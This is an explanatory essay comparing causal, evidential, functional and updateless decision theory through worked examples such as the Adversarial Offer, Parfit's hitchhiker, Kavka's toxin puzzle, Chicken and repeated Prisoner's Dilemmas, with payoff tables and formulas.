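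Because the boxes are symmetric, she would also pay to switch from B to C or from C to A. Even if she knows all this in advance, no first choice would stop her from paying later. The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so her average loss is $60. Whichever box it is, she could have asked for it at the start and kept her $60.

This argument relies only on the principle that, of two options, an agent must choose the one that CDT would rank higher no matter which she chose. It doesn't depend on the disputed version of CDT. Gallow rejects orthodox CDT but accepts this principle, and so accepts that the agent should pay.

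Causal decision theorists usually say that two-boxers do poorly in Newcomb's problem because the predictor offers more money to one-boxers. Gallow thinks this explanation fails here, because someone who never paid to switch would make more money in the same environment. Schwarz disagrees, because if the predictor is perfect, an agent who will switch starts with a box that contains the bill, and one who won't switch starts with an empty box. But he acknowledges that the agents who switch don't have worse options at the first stage, since everyone chooses from the same three boxes: one with $100, one with nothing and one with a bill for $100.

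### Can the loss be acceptable?

A causal decision theorist could accept that these cases are possible but call them irrelevant, because CDT wasn't designed for such strange situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this defense to complaining that somebody has tested a car underwater. They admit they have little to say in reply, but they don't expect the defense to satisfy many decision theorists. The Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantage over its rival. Even if CDT doesn't apply to predictable agents such as computer programs, people will still want a theory that does.

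Alternatively, she could accept the loss as a consequence of making several separate choices. Gallow calls paying to switch "an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". An agent who can't bind her future self is like a group of people who each choose rationally but together bring about a result that is bad for all of them. Another of Schwarz's posts, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, compares her to a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When two players defect, both could have done better by cooperating, but that is no criticism of either, since neither controls the other. In the same way, an agent choosing now doesn't directly control what she will choose later.

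Schwarz nevertheless doubts that Utility Cycle is a tragedy of the commons. He argues that such tragedies arise because people want different things, whereas the agent wants the same total payoff at both stages. An example in Jack Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* suggests that wanting the same thing isn't enough to prevent conflict, because the agent's earlier and later selves can have different evidence.

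In the example, which Spencer adapts from Ahmed, a transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if he expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Whatever he predicted, she loses $15 overall if she takes both boxes and bets that he was right, and gains $25 if she takes only the opaque box and bets that he was wrong.

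Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the causal decision theorist starts out thinking either prediction equally likely. The first number in each cell is the expected value before she chooses any boxes, and the second is the expected value once she knows which boxes she took.

| | Bet that he was right | Bet that he was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
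| Take both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between her earlier and later selves. The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, and the later self does better by betting that the predictor was right, whatever the other does. Together they lose $15 when they could have gained $25. Spencer, although a critic of CDT, thinks both choices are rational and that losing money over a series of choices doesn't by itself refute the theory.

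EDT agents can lose in such series too. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a case in which they predictably do worse than CDT agents. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gallow discusses, an EDT agent would give up $60 to avoid learning what the boxes contain. She expects $90 if she chooses without knowing, but if she knew, she would choose the other box, from which she now expects only $20.

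Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some changes of plan are reasonable. A CDT agent would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor scans her brain but not afterwards, and the scan explains the change. But in the version of the Adversarial Offer with an opt-out, the seller made his prediction on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. They add that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, and CDT is one way of doing that. It would be odd to accept those arguments but ignore a Dutch book against CDT.

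Spencer's own argument against CDT uses a case in which the agent's earlier and later selves have no such conflict. It starts from *The Frustrater*, a problem he devised with Ian Wells. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, all $100 is in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The CDT values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes a box, and if the predictor is almost perfect, she gets almost nothing on average.

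Suppose she must first choose between Room 1, where she gets $35, and Room 2, where she faces The Frustrater. A CDT agent who knows how she would choose in Room 2 expects to get almost nothing there, so she takes the $35, even though she could have taken the $40 envelope in Room 2. Spencer argues that a rational agent always prefers a choice that includes a guaranteed $40 to one that can only give her $35, because extra options can't make a perfectly rational agent worse off.

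A conflict between her two selves can't explain this. If she thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value either box at $50 and the envelope at $40, both more than the $35 in Room 1. Similarly, if the buyer on Monday thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted B1 or B2, then by CDT's calculation both of her selves value buying a box at $0.50, buying nothing at $0 and paying to cancel at −$0.20. She still pays to cancel because she expects that whichever box she buys will probably be empty.

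A causal decision theorist can give Schwarz's reply here too. If the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, she averages $50 in Room 2 and has no reason to avoid it. If the predictor can, Spencer thinks she is right to choose Room 1, given what she would do in Room 2. He thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2 instead of the envelope. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise trace Monday's loss to what she would do on Tuesday. Even someone who refuses to judge a decision theory by a series of choices has to explain why she should buy a box on Tuesday, when she has only one choice to make.

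## Can a causal decision theorist protect itself by committing in advance?

Most of the losses so far come from a choice that the agent would have liked to settle earlier. CDT often recommends doing so, because committing early can change what other people later predict about her. But CDT gives her no reason to commit in response to a prediction that somebody has already made, because committing can't change that prediction.

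### Binding oneself before the prediction

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a program that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. Somebody is about to copy it, and the two copies will play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. If the program leaves its code alone, both copies will defect and get 1 each. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will inherit the change and get 2 each. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, even though the new program will no longer follow CDT.

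CDT gives the opposite advice once the copies exist. Suppose the program didn't rewrite itself before it was copied, and each copy can now rewrite itself separately. Neither copy can affect what the other does, so becoming a cooperator would only lower its own payoff by 1, and CDT recommends no change. The goals and the game are the same as before, but rewriting now changes only one copy instead of both.

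People can't change how they make decisions so easily. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined that his car had broken down in a desert at midnight. A passing driver would take him home for a large reward, which he could pay only on arrival. In the example, Parfit never knowingly does what is worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. He knows he would have nothing to gain by paying once he was home, so he can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert.

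*Functional Decision Theory* puts figures on a version of this case, which philosophers call *Parfit's hitchhiker*. Dying in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000 for the ride, and he can tell an honest promise from a lie 99% of the time. A traveller who will pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1% chance that the driver wrongly disbelieves her. One who won't pay gets a ride only if the driver misses her lie, and loses $990,000 on average. With these stakes, a policy of paying does better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

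In the city, though, a CDT agent keeps her $1,000, because paying can't cause a ride she has already had. An EDT agent does the same, because she already knows she got the ride. In the desert, a CDT agent values a contract that would force her to pay at up to $979,010. The contract works because the driver who might pick her up judges her after she signs it. She gains by giving up an option, like the player in Chicken who tears off his steering wheel. If both sides can do this, each has a reason to commit first.

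### Predictions already made

Suppose the driver had instead studied the traveller's character a week earlier and decided then whether he would ever give her a ride. Under CDT, she now has no reason to sign the contract. Signing it can't change his decision, and it will cost her $1,000 if he stops for her.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how expensive this limit can be. In *Retro Blackmail*, the researcher with the computer virus uses a copy of the trading program's original code to predict whether the program would pay him. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the program can rewrite itself so that it will never pay, and his prediction takes this into account. The table gives the program's result in millions of dollars if the virus does exactly $150 million of damage.

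| | He predicted that it would rewrite itself | He predicted that it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| It rewrites itself | 0 | −150 |
| It leaves its code alone | 0 | −100 |

The program's choice can't affect the researcher's prediction, which he bases on the old code. If he predicted a rewrite, he won't release the virus, and the rewrite makes no difference. If he predicted no rewrite, he will release it, and rewriting itself to refuse payment would cost the program an extra $50 million. CDT therefore recommends leaving the code alone. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus and collects $100 million. A program that was sure he had predicted no rewrite would pay $49 million to stop anyone else from rewriting it.

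The program would also turn down the change if it were offered before the researcher got the code, because he will work from the original version, which nothing the program does now can alter. Anyone who keeps an old copy of a CDT program can therefore exploit its later versions.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* names the successor that a CDT agent would write to face Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor made his prediction after it was created, and both boxes if he made it before. A comment on the LessWrong post *Can you control the past* adds that the successor would take both boxes in the second case even if the predictor could have foreseen the redesign.

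*Functional Decision Theory* treats this as a defect, because a correct theory should endorse its own use. It also points out that binding oneself takes foresight and often money, and argues that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT's advice changes over time and don't consider this irrational. They can point out that signing a contract in the desert causes the driver to stop, while paying him in the city only loses money.

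### Intending without being bound

If the traveller has no contract to sign, she might try simply deciding to pay. Parfit considered this for his own case, since making the decision would be good for him, but argued that he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. To make the decision, he would have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, reduced the difficulty to a case where the agent only has to form an intention. A billionaire offers to pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in her account hours before the time to drink, and she is free to change her mind.

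Somers (2010), in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, separates two steps in the argument that a CDT agent can't win. First, the agent wouldn't drink the toxin, because by the afternoon she will already have won or lost the money. Second, if she knows at midnight that she won't drink it, she can't intend to. Somers doubts the second step, because people can talk themselves into believing that they have no choice or that their word binds them. But a CDT agent who understands her own reasoning can't rely on fooling herself.

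A sincere intention is valuable even if the billionaire can't detect it perfectly. Wapner (2024) gives current estimates of 70% to 80% for the accuracy of lie detectors. At 75%, someone who says she intends to drink wins $750,000 on average if she means it and $250,000 if she doesn't. Meaning it is worth $500,000, minus whatever the illness costs her if she goes on to drink.

One of Somers's readers suggests signing a contract to give $1 million to a charity she dislikes if she doesn't drink. This would work, and CDT recommends it, because she would then rather be ill for a day than lose the money. But signing the contract is another way of binding herself, and the harder problem is whether she can manage without doing so.

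The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that she can. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if she would have chosen differently later without a plan. He contrasted her with a *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts her later choices and rejects any plan she wouldn't carry out. A CDT agent who plans ahead is sophisticated in this sense. A resolute traveller promises to pay for a ride, gets it and pays, without the cost of a contract.

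The usual objection is that her reason for making the plan is gone by the time she has to act on it. Once she is in the city, she has already had the ride, and paying gets her nothing. She might still want to pay, perhaps to stick to her plans, but that desire would have to outweigh $1,000. If it does, the payoffs leave out something she cares about, and she is no longer the agent in the example. If it doesn't, she won't pay, and the driver will foresee this.

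The philosopher David Gauthier later argued in reply that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. The traveller's plan passes this test, since she is alive and $1,000 poorer. So does the plan of someone who wins Kavka's prize, since she gets $1 million and a day of illness. But the test does not protect a driver in Chicken whose opponent commits first. If she resolved to go straight and finds that her opponent has already committed to doing the same, keeping to her plan would get her −10. Without the plan, she would have swerved for −1. Her plan therefore fails the test, and she swerves.

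### Cooperating with one's own kind

Gauthier's best-known proposal, in *Morals by Agreement*, concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *straightforward maximiser* always picks the act best for her given what she expects others to do, as CDT recommends. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates if she expects her partner to cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two constrained maximisers who recognised each other would cooperate even in the last round of a game of known length, so backward induction couldn't start.

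Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

Whether constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones depends on how well people recognise one another. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one by defecting while the other cooperates. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. In all other meetings, both players defect and get 1.

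A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and gains 1 over mutual defection if they recognise each other. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and loses 1 if he exploits her. Her average payoff is

1 + rp − (1 − r)q

A straightforward maximiser does better than 1 only by exploiting a constrained one, which gets him 3. His average payoff is

1 + 2rq

Constraint pays if rp − (1 − r)q is more than 2rq. Adding (1 − r)q to both sides gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives

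p/q > 1 + 1/r

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must be above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.3 |
| Nearly 100% | 2 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and p is 80%. If q is 20%, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If q rises to 30%, constrained maximisers average 1.25 and straightforward ones 1.3, so constrained maximisers now do worse.

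A CDT agent who could change her own character before anyone read it would use this formula to decide whether to become a constrained maximiser. If she can't bind herself, she faces the traveller's problem again. When a partner recognises her as constrained and is about to cooperate, she gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect her to carry out her intention to cooperate if she benefits from ignoring it.

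Gauthier answered that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. Parfit offers a counterexample. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him crazy for a while, then tells the robber to go ahead and shoot them because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug and to leave its effects in place while the robber was in the house, but what he says and does under its influence is still irrational.

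The story refutes the general principle that acting on a useful disposition is always rational. It doesn't rule out Gauthier's conclusion about cooperation, since a constrained maximiser can still reason about what to do and the drugged man can't. But whether the act is called rational hardly matters for avoiding exploitation, because the driver in the desert only needs to know whether the traveller will pay.

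The calculation also has problems. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extends Gauthier's model to include accidental exploitation, which can happen when one constrained maximiser recognises another but goes unrecognised herself. Franssen argues that even with this improvement, the case for constraint may hold only for a single person joining a population who follow simple rules and aren't rational actors. If everyone chooses a disposition, r depends on their choices. With p/q at 3, constraint does better than the alternative when more than half the population is constrained and worse when less than half is, so people who all reasoned this way could end up either all constrained or all unconstrained.

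The rule is also hard to apply when two constrained maximisers meet, because each makes her move depend on the other's. A program that followed the rule literally might never move. The philosopher Peter Danielson built an approximation that cooperates with itself, but he also built a rival, *reciprocal cooperation*, which cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. This rival does as well as constrained maximisation against itself, constant defectors and constrained maximisers. Against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 3 and constrained maximisation gets 2. An agent who picks a disposition purely for gain therefore has a reason to prefer reciprocal cooperation.

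### Suspecting that one is the simulation

None of this gives a CDT agent a reason to resist a predictor who has already made his prediction. Another proposal does, by changing her beliefs but not her decision rule. Like the driver in Chicken whose opponent simulated her, she may be the simulation, in which case her choice would cause the prediction.

In Newcomb's problem, Cooper and colleagues start with an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box gains the real agent $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is better by $499,500 on average, as long as she cares about the real agent's money in both cases. CDT would still recommend it if she thought her chance of being simulated was only about 0.1%. The traveller in the city would also pay the driver if she thought there was slightly more than a 0.1% chance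 that she was only part of his forecast.

Philosophers disagree about how likely she should think it is that she is simulated. Suppose the predictor who tosses a coin simulates her on tails and decides at random whether to fill the opaque box on heads, so that he is right 75% of the time. On one view, being asked to choose gives her no evidence about the coin, so tails has a probability of 1/2 and she is the simulation with probability 1/4. On the other view, called *thirding*, she should assign a probability of 1/3 to each position she could be in: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. CDT recommends taking one box on both views.

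The same reasoning can lead a causal decision theorist to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose her partner simulates her and then plays whatever the simulation played. If she is the simulation, cooperating raises the real player's payoff by 2, because the partner will cooperate instead of defecting. If she is real, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1. CDT therefore recommends cooperating if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is above 1/3.

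Cooper and colleagues asked how far this approach extends. They considered an agent who can randomise, so her policy assigns a probability to each possible act. They used a function to describe how the behaviour of a predictor or twin depends on that policy. They judged which policy is best by the evidential standard, and proved different results for different kinds of dependence.

| How the other's behaviour depends on her policy | Result |
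|---|---|
| As if the other ran a fixed number of simulations and responded to what they did | CDT with thirding permits the best policy |
| Smoothly, so that the function has a derivative everywhere | CDT permits the best policy, given suitable beliefs about whom she might be |
| Continuously, but perhaps with sharp corners | The problem can be approximated with simulations, and some policies that CDT permits there get ever closer to the best ones |
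| With sudden jumps | In at least one problem, CDT doesn't permit the best policy under any reasonable beliefs of this kind |

"Reasonable" is a mild requirement here. The agent has to give some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. When she is such a copy, she also has to think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it. A predictor who punished even the slightest chance of a coin toss would create a sudden jump. The positive results also assume that the agent and those who depend on her randomise independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that the results need this assumption.

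Even where the results hold, CDT permits the best policy but doesn't require it, and it may also permit much worse ones. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. Each time Theodora chooses, she acts as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea, and she follows the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore thinks there is a 6/7 chance that she is one of the six simulations. CDT permits three policies in this case.

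| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

The third policy is the best available, and the second is the worst. CDT permits both because it tests a policy only by the rate at which her average payoff starts to change as she shifts slightly towards either act. A policy passes if that rate is not positive in either direction. At the worst policy, the rate is zero in both directions, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley.

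The approach also requires some odd beliefs. A driver who reads faces, or a predictor who examines DNA, doesn't obviously create anyone who could wonder whether she was real. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction anyway if it is certain to match what she does. They also consider twins who wear shoes of different colours. To get the best policy from CDT, each twin may have to give some probability to being the twin in the other colour, despite seeing her own shoes. If she trusts her eyes, she knows which twin she is, and under CDT she should defect.

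## What do theories that choose policies recommend in these games?

A CDT agent can protect herself with a contract, or by suspecting that she is a simulation, without giving up her decision rule. Several newer theories instead change the rule in one or both of two ways, which people often conflate. The first is to evaluate whole policies rather than single acts. The second is to assume, when comparing options, that every copy and prediction of the agent's decision procedure changes along with her choice.

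### Two separate changes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses two problems to separate the changes. In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, the agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if he expected her to leave the $1,000 behind when she saw the million. A CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because her choice can't make it disappear. An agent who ranks policies before looking prefers to leave the $1,000 if she sees the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, that policy averages $990,010, while always taking both boxes averages $11,000. She can reach this conclusion by counting only physical effects, as long as her policy was already in place when the predictor examined her.

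An agent who evaluates policies may still defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of herself. Suppose two computers run the same program. If the agent counts only physical effects, changing the policy on her computer doesn't change the other computer, so defecting still gains her 1. She cooperates only if she supposes that the program itself gives a different result, which would change the result on both computers.

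| | Counts only physical effects | Also varies copies and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates acts, given what she has seen | CDT: takes both boxes, defects | Takes both boxes, cooperates |
| Evaluates policies, setting aside what she has seen | Policy-based CDT: takes one box, defects | FDT and UDT: take one box, cooperate |

### The formulas

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for causal models makes the differences exact. The expression do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, recalculating everything downstream of X and leaving the rest alone. E[U | …] is the expected utility under that supposition. A CDT agent who has observed x picks the act a with the highest

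E[U | do(act = a), observed = x]

*Policy-based CDT*, a version of which Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends, replaces the act with a policy π and drops the observation:

E[U | do(policy = π)]

The agent finds the best policy and then does what it prescribes for her situation. MacDermott and colleagues point out that she must also choose the policy without taking into account what she has already seen, because otherwise she would nearly always do what CDT recommends.

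*Functional decision theory* (FDT) varies the output of the agent's decision procedure. Leaving out the symbols for her beliefs, the formula in *Functional Decision Theory* is

E[U | do(FDT(x) = a)]

where FDT(x) is the procedure's output when she observes x. Her own act is downstream of that output, and so is everything else that depends on the procedure, including copies and predictions. The observation only determines which output she varies. An FDT agent who sees the million therefore leaves the $1,000. She reasons that if her procedure took both boxes on seeing the million, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would probably be looking at an empty box.

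*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, selects a complete policy in the same way. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives a general rule for this family of theories. The agent finds the policy π with the highest

Σₒ P(o if the procedure outputs π) × U(o)

where o ranges over the possible outcomes, and then applies π to whatever she observes.

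FDT's published formula chooses the output for one input at a time, while UDT chooses the outputs for all inputs together. The difference occasionally matters. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if they give different answers. A policy settles both answers at once, but an agent who chooses only her answer to "1" has to guess what her copy will answer to "2". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who introduced FDT, prefer the policy version, and the results below use it.

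Both theories need to distinguish dependence from coincidence. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world work out 6,288 + 1,048, their answers agree because they calculate the same function. The calculators might also both happen to be pink, but painting one green would not change the other. When an FDT agent imagines making a different choice, it supposes that anything calculating the same function would also give a different output, but that things which match only by coincidence would stay the same.

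### One round against a copy

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, an FDT agent compares two cases. If the shared procedure outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets 2. If it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates, even though she doesn't care about her copy's payoff.

Even when she is sure that her copy will cooperate, she can't get 3 by defecting, because she defects only if the procedure outputs "defect", and then her copy defects too. Randomising doesn't help either. If the procedure cooperates with probability c and the two players randomise independently, each gets 1 + c on average, which is highest when c is 1.

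Cooperating can be better even if the opponent isn't an exact copy of the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time. Suppose he matches her move with probability m, whichever move she makes. Cooperating gets her 2 if he matches and 0 if he doesn't, for an average of 2m. Defecting gets her 1 if he matches and 3 if he doesn't, for an average of 3 − 2m. Cooperating is therefore better when m is above 0.75, as it is in the paper's example.

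| Chance of a match | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 |

A CDT agent may accept every number in this table and still defect, because she uses the same probability that the other player cooperates when she evaluates each of her two moves.

### Chicken

An FDT driver has to work out whether the other driver's move depends on her decision procedure. It does if he is a CDT driver who can foresee her move. If her procedure outputs "go straight", he foresees this and swerves, which gives her +1. If it outputs "swerve", he goes straight, which gives her −1. She therefore goes straight. If he can't foresee her move, his choice doesn't depend on her procedure, so she plays her best response to what she expects him to do, as a CDT driver would.

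Against an imperfect predictor who best-responds to his forecast, a driver who chooses policies goes straight if the predictor is right more than five times in six, because going straight is then the better policy. She therefore avoids the loss that the CDT driver suffers when the predictor's accuracy is between five in six and 90%.

An FDT driver who faces a copy swerves. Both drivers get 0 if their shared procedure outputs "swerve" and −10 if it outputs "go straight". If it goes straight with probability s, each averages −10s², so any chance of going straight makes both worse off. A CDT driver who faces a copy can't settle on either act. If she expects to swerve, she expects her copy to swerve too, and then she prefers to go straight. Her beliefs are stable only if she thinks each of them will go straight with probability 1/10, in which case they average −0.1. Two drivers with different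 procedures are in more danger, since each may adopt a policy of going straight.

If the other driver is committed to going straight regardless of what anyone predicts, the FDT driver swerves. His move doesn't depend on her decision procedure, so she is choosing between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing. She does no better than a CDT driver here, and either of them would lose to a car with a rock on its accelerator.

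The recommendation changes if he commits only because he expects her to give way. Suppose he tears off his steering wheel if he predicts that she would swerve on seeing it gone, and swerves otherwise. She sees what he has done before she moves. If his prediction is right with probability *a*, a policy of giving way when the wheel is gone gets her −1 when he predicts correctly and +1 when he doesn't, an average of 1 − 2*a*. A policy of never giving way gets her +1 when he predicts correctly and −10 when he doesn't, an average of 11*a* − 10. Never giving way is better when *a* is above 11/13, or about 85%.

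At 90% accuracy, the firm policy averages −0.1 and the yielding policy −0.8. But the firm driver crashes in one game out of ten, and each time she can see beforehand that the other driver has no steering wheel. FDT recommends going straight even then. Schwarz and others consider this kind of advice irrational.

FDT doesn't tell an agent to act as if she had made every commitment that would have been useful. Barnett gives the example of a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the buyer. Registering last year would have earned her a $100 discount, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is the probability that she registered, joining is worth 50p − 50(1 − p) dollars, so she should join only if p is above one half. Registering and joining was the best plan, but if she joins on the assumption that she registered, she could lose $50. Likewise, a driver who wishes she had torn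 off her steering wheel gains nothing by driving as if she had, unless the other driver's move depends on what she would do.

### Ten rounds

Two copies with the same policy make the same move in every round. They do best by cooperating in all ten rounds, which gives them 20 each. In round 10, the FDT player compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates, so backward induction can't start.

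Against tit for tat, a player who chooses policies plays exactly as a CDT player does and wins by 21 to 18, because tit for tat responds to her previous move and doesn't predict her next one.

A CDT player does much worse if he can foresee the policy of an opponent who chooses policies. She can take the role of the leader who won by 23 to 11, and unlike a CDT leader, she doesn't need to bind herself to cooperate in round 10. If her policy were to defect in that round, he would have foreseen it and refused at the start, and she would have got only 10 in total. She therefore cooperates in round 10, although she knows that he is about to defect, and gets 0 in that round.

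Arbital describes a similar deal for a game with no known last round. The policy-chooser announces that she will cooperate in two rounds out of three if the CDT player always cooperates, and will defect forever if he ever defects. With the same payoffs as here, he gets 4 points every three rounds if he accepts and 3 if he refuses, so he accepts, and she gets 7.

These results hold only if the CDT player knows her policy. If he is certain that she will defect throughout, and nothing about her procedure can change his mind, he defects throughout, and so does she.

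A blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay gets nothing from an FDT agent, because he expects her to refuse and so leaves her alone. If he threatens everyone regardless of what he expects, she pays.

### The results side by side

Predictions and copies are perfect unless the table gives a figure. The CDT player's 10 points against a copy and against another CDT player are calculated assuming common knowledge of rationality.

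| Game and opponent | CDT agent gets | FDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, copy | 1 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 90% chance of a match | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Chicken, CDT driver who foresees her move | −1 or +1 | +1 |
| Chicken, predictor who is right 85% of the time | −0.85 | −0.65 |
| Chicken, copy | −0.1 | 0 |
| Chicken, driver committed regardless | −1 | −1 |
| Ten rounds, copy | 10 | 20 |
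| Ten rounds, tit for tat | 21 | 21 |
| Ten rounds, CDT player who foresees her policy | 10 | 23 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | −$100 million | 0 |

FDT does at least as well in every row, but somebody could easily add a row where it does worse. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a person who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while other agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair, and claim only that FDT does best in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem and not on how she decides. They admit they don't have an exact definition of fairness.

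### When does a policy begin?

Policy-based CDT can match some of FDT's results without assuming anything about abstract procedures. How many it matches depends on when the agent's policy starts to exist. In Retro Blackmail, a researcher predicts a program's behaviour from an old copy of its code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that a policy-based CDT program would still pay the blackmail, because the policy it chooses now can't affect the old copy.

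Barnett disagrees, defining an agent's policy as the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements its decision procedure. For a program, that is the original source code, which gave rise to both the program and the researcher's copy. Choosing a policy therefore counts as causing the researcher's prediction, so the program refuses to pay.

This makes cooperation between identical programs depend on where the programs came from. In one of Barnett's examples, a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that follows it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both machines, so each machine's choice affects both and they cooperate. In the other, the professor only asks each student to build a machine that uses their favourite decision theory, and the students happen to write the same algorithm. Each machine has its own policy,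 so they defect. The machines are equally certain to match in both cases and would gain just as much from mutual cooperation, so it is hard to see why their history should matter.

Barnett also has trouble separating the policy from what influences it. A gene that makes someone want to smoke might count as part of her policy about smoking, or only as something that affects it. Barnett says that where to draw the line is "worryingly arbitrary".

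### If a fixed procedure gave a different output

FDT treats the two pairs of machines alike because both pairs run the same procedure. But it relies on supposing that a procedure gives an output it doesn't actually give, and nobody has fully explained how to make sense of that. A mathematical function has only one output for each input. If an agent's procedure outputs "cooperate", asking what would happen if it output "defect" is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were 3,159. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Barnett objects that the agent could therefore "prove" that her worse option would lead to something wonderful, and choose it.

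One formal version of UDT searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program outputs this policy, the result is that outcome", starting with the best outcome. In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150, in millions of dollars. The search finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because a program that pays gets blackmailed. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so UDT selects refusal. Nobody has to point out the copies of the program, because any valid proof must take them into account.

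Suppose we use the same method to evaluate a program that always outputs "low". The options "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. The search can easily prove that the program never outputs "medium". It can then also prove the statement "if it outputs medium, the result is 3", because the first half of the statement is false. The method may therefore select "medium" as the best option.

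A program that uses the method on itself avoids this trap. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would treat that policy as having the best outcome and choose it, which contradicts the proof. As long as the proof system is consistent, no such proof exists. But the method requires determining which statements have proofs, which no actual program can always do, and it can't handle outcomes that are only probable.

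Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its negation must be a contradiction. People can also think about how a different decision would have changed what others expected of them.

Barnett suggests supposing instead that the agent used a different procedure, which involves no contradiction. *Functional Decision Theory* considers a similar idea and finds that the problem remains. The predictor has studied the procedure the agent really uses, so to work out what he would have predicted, she has to suppose that this procedure behaved like the new one. That again means supposing that a fixed function has a different output. Barnett would reply that the agent's policy physically causes the prediction, but that brings back the question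 of when the policy began.

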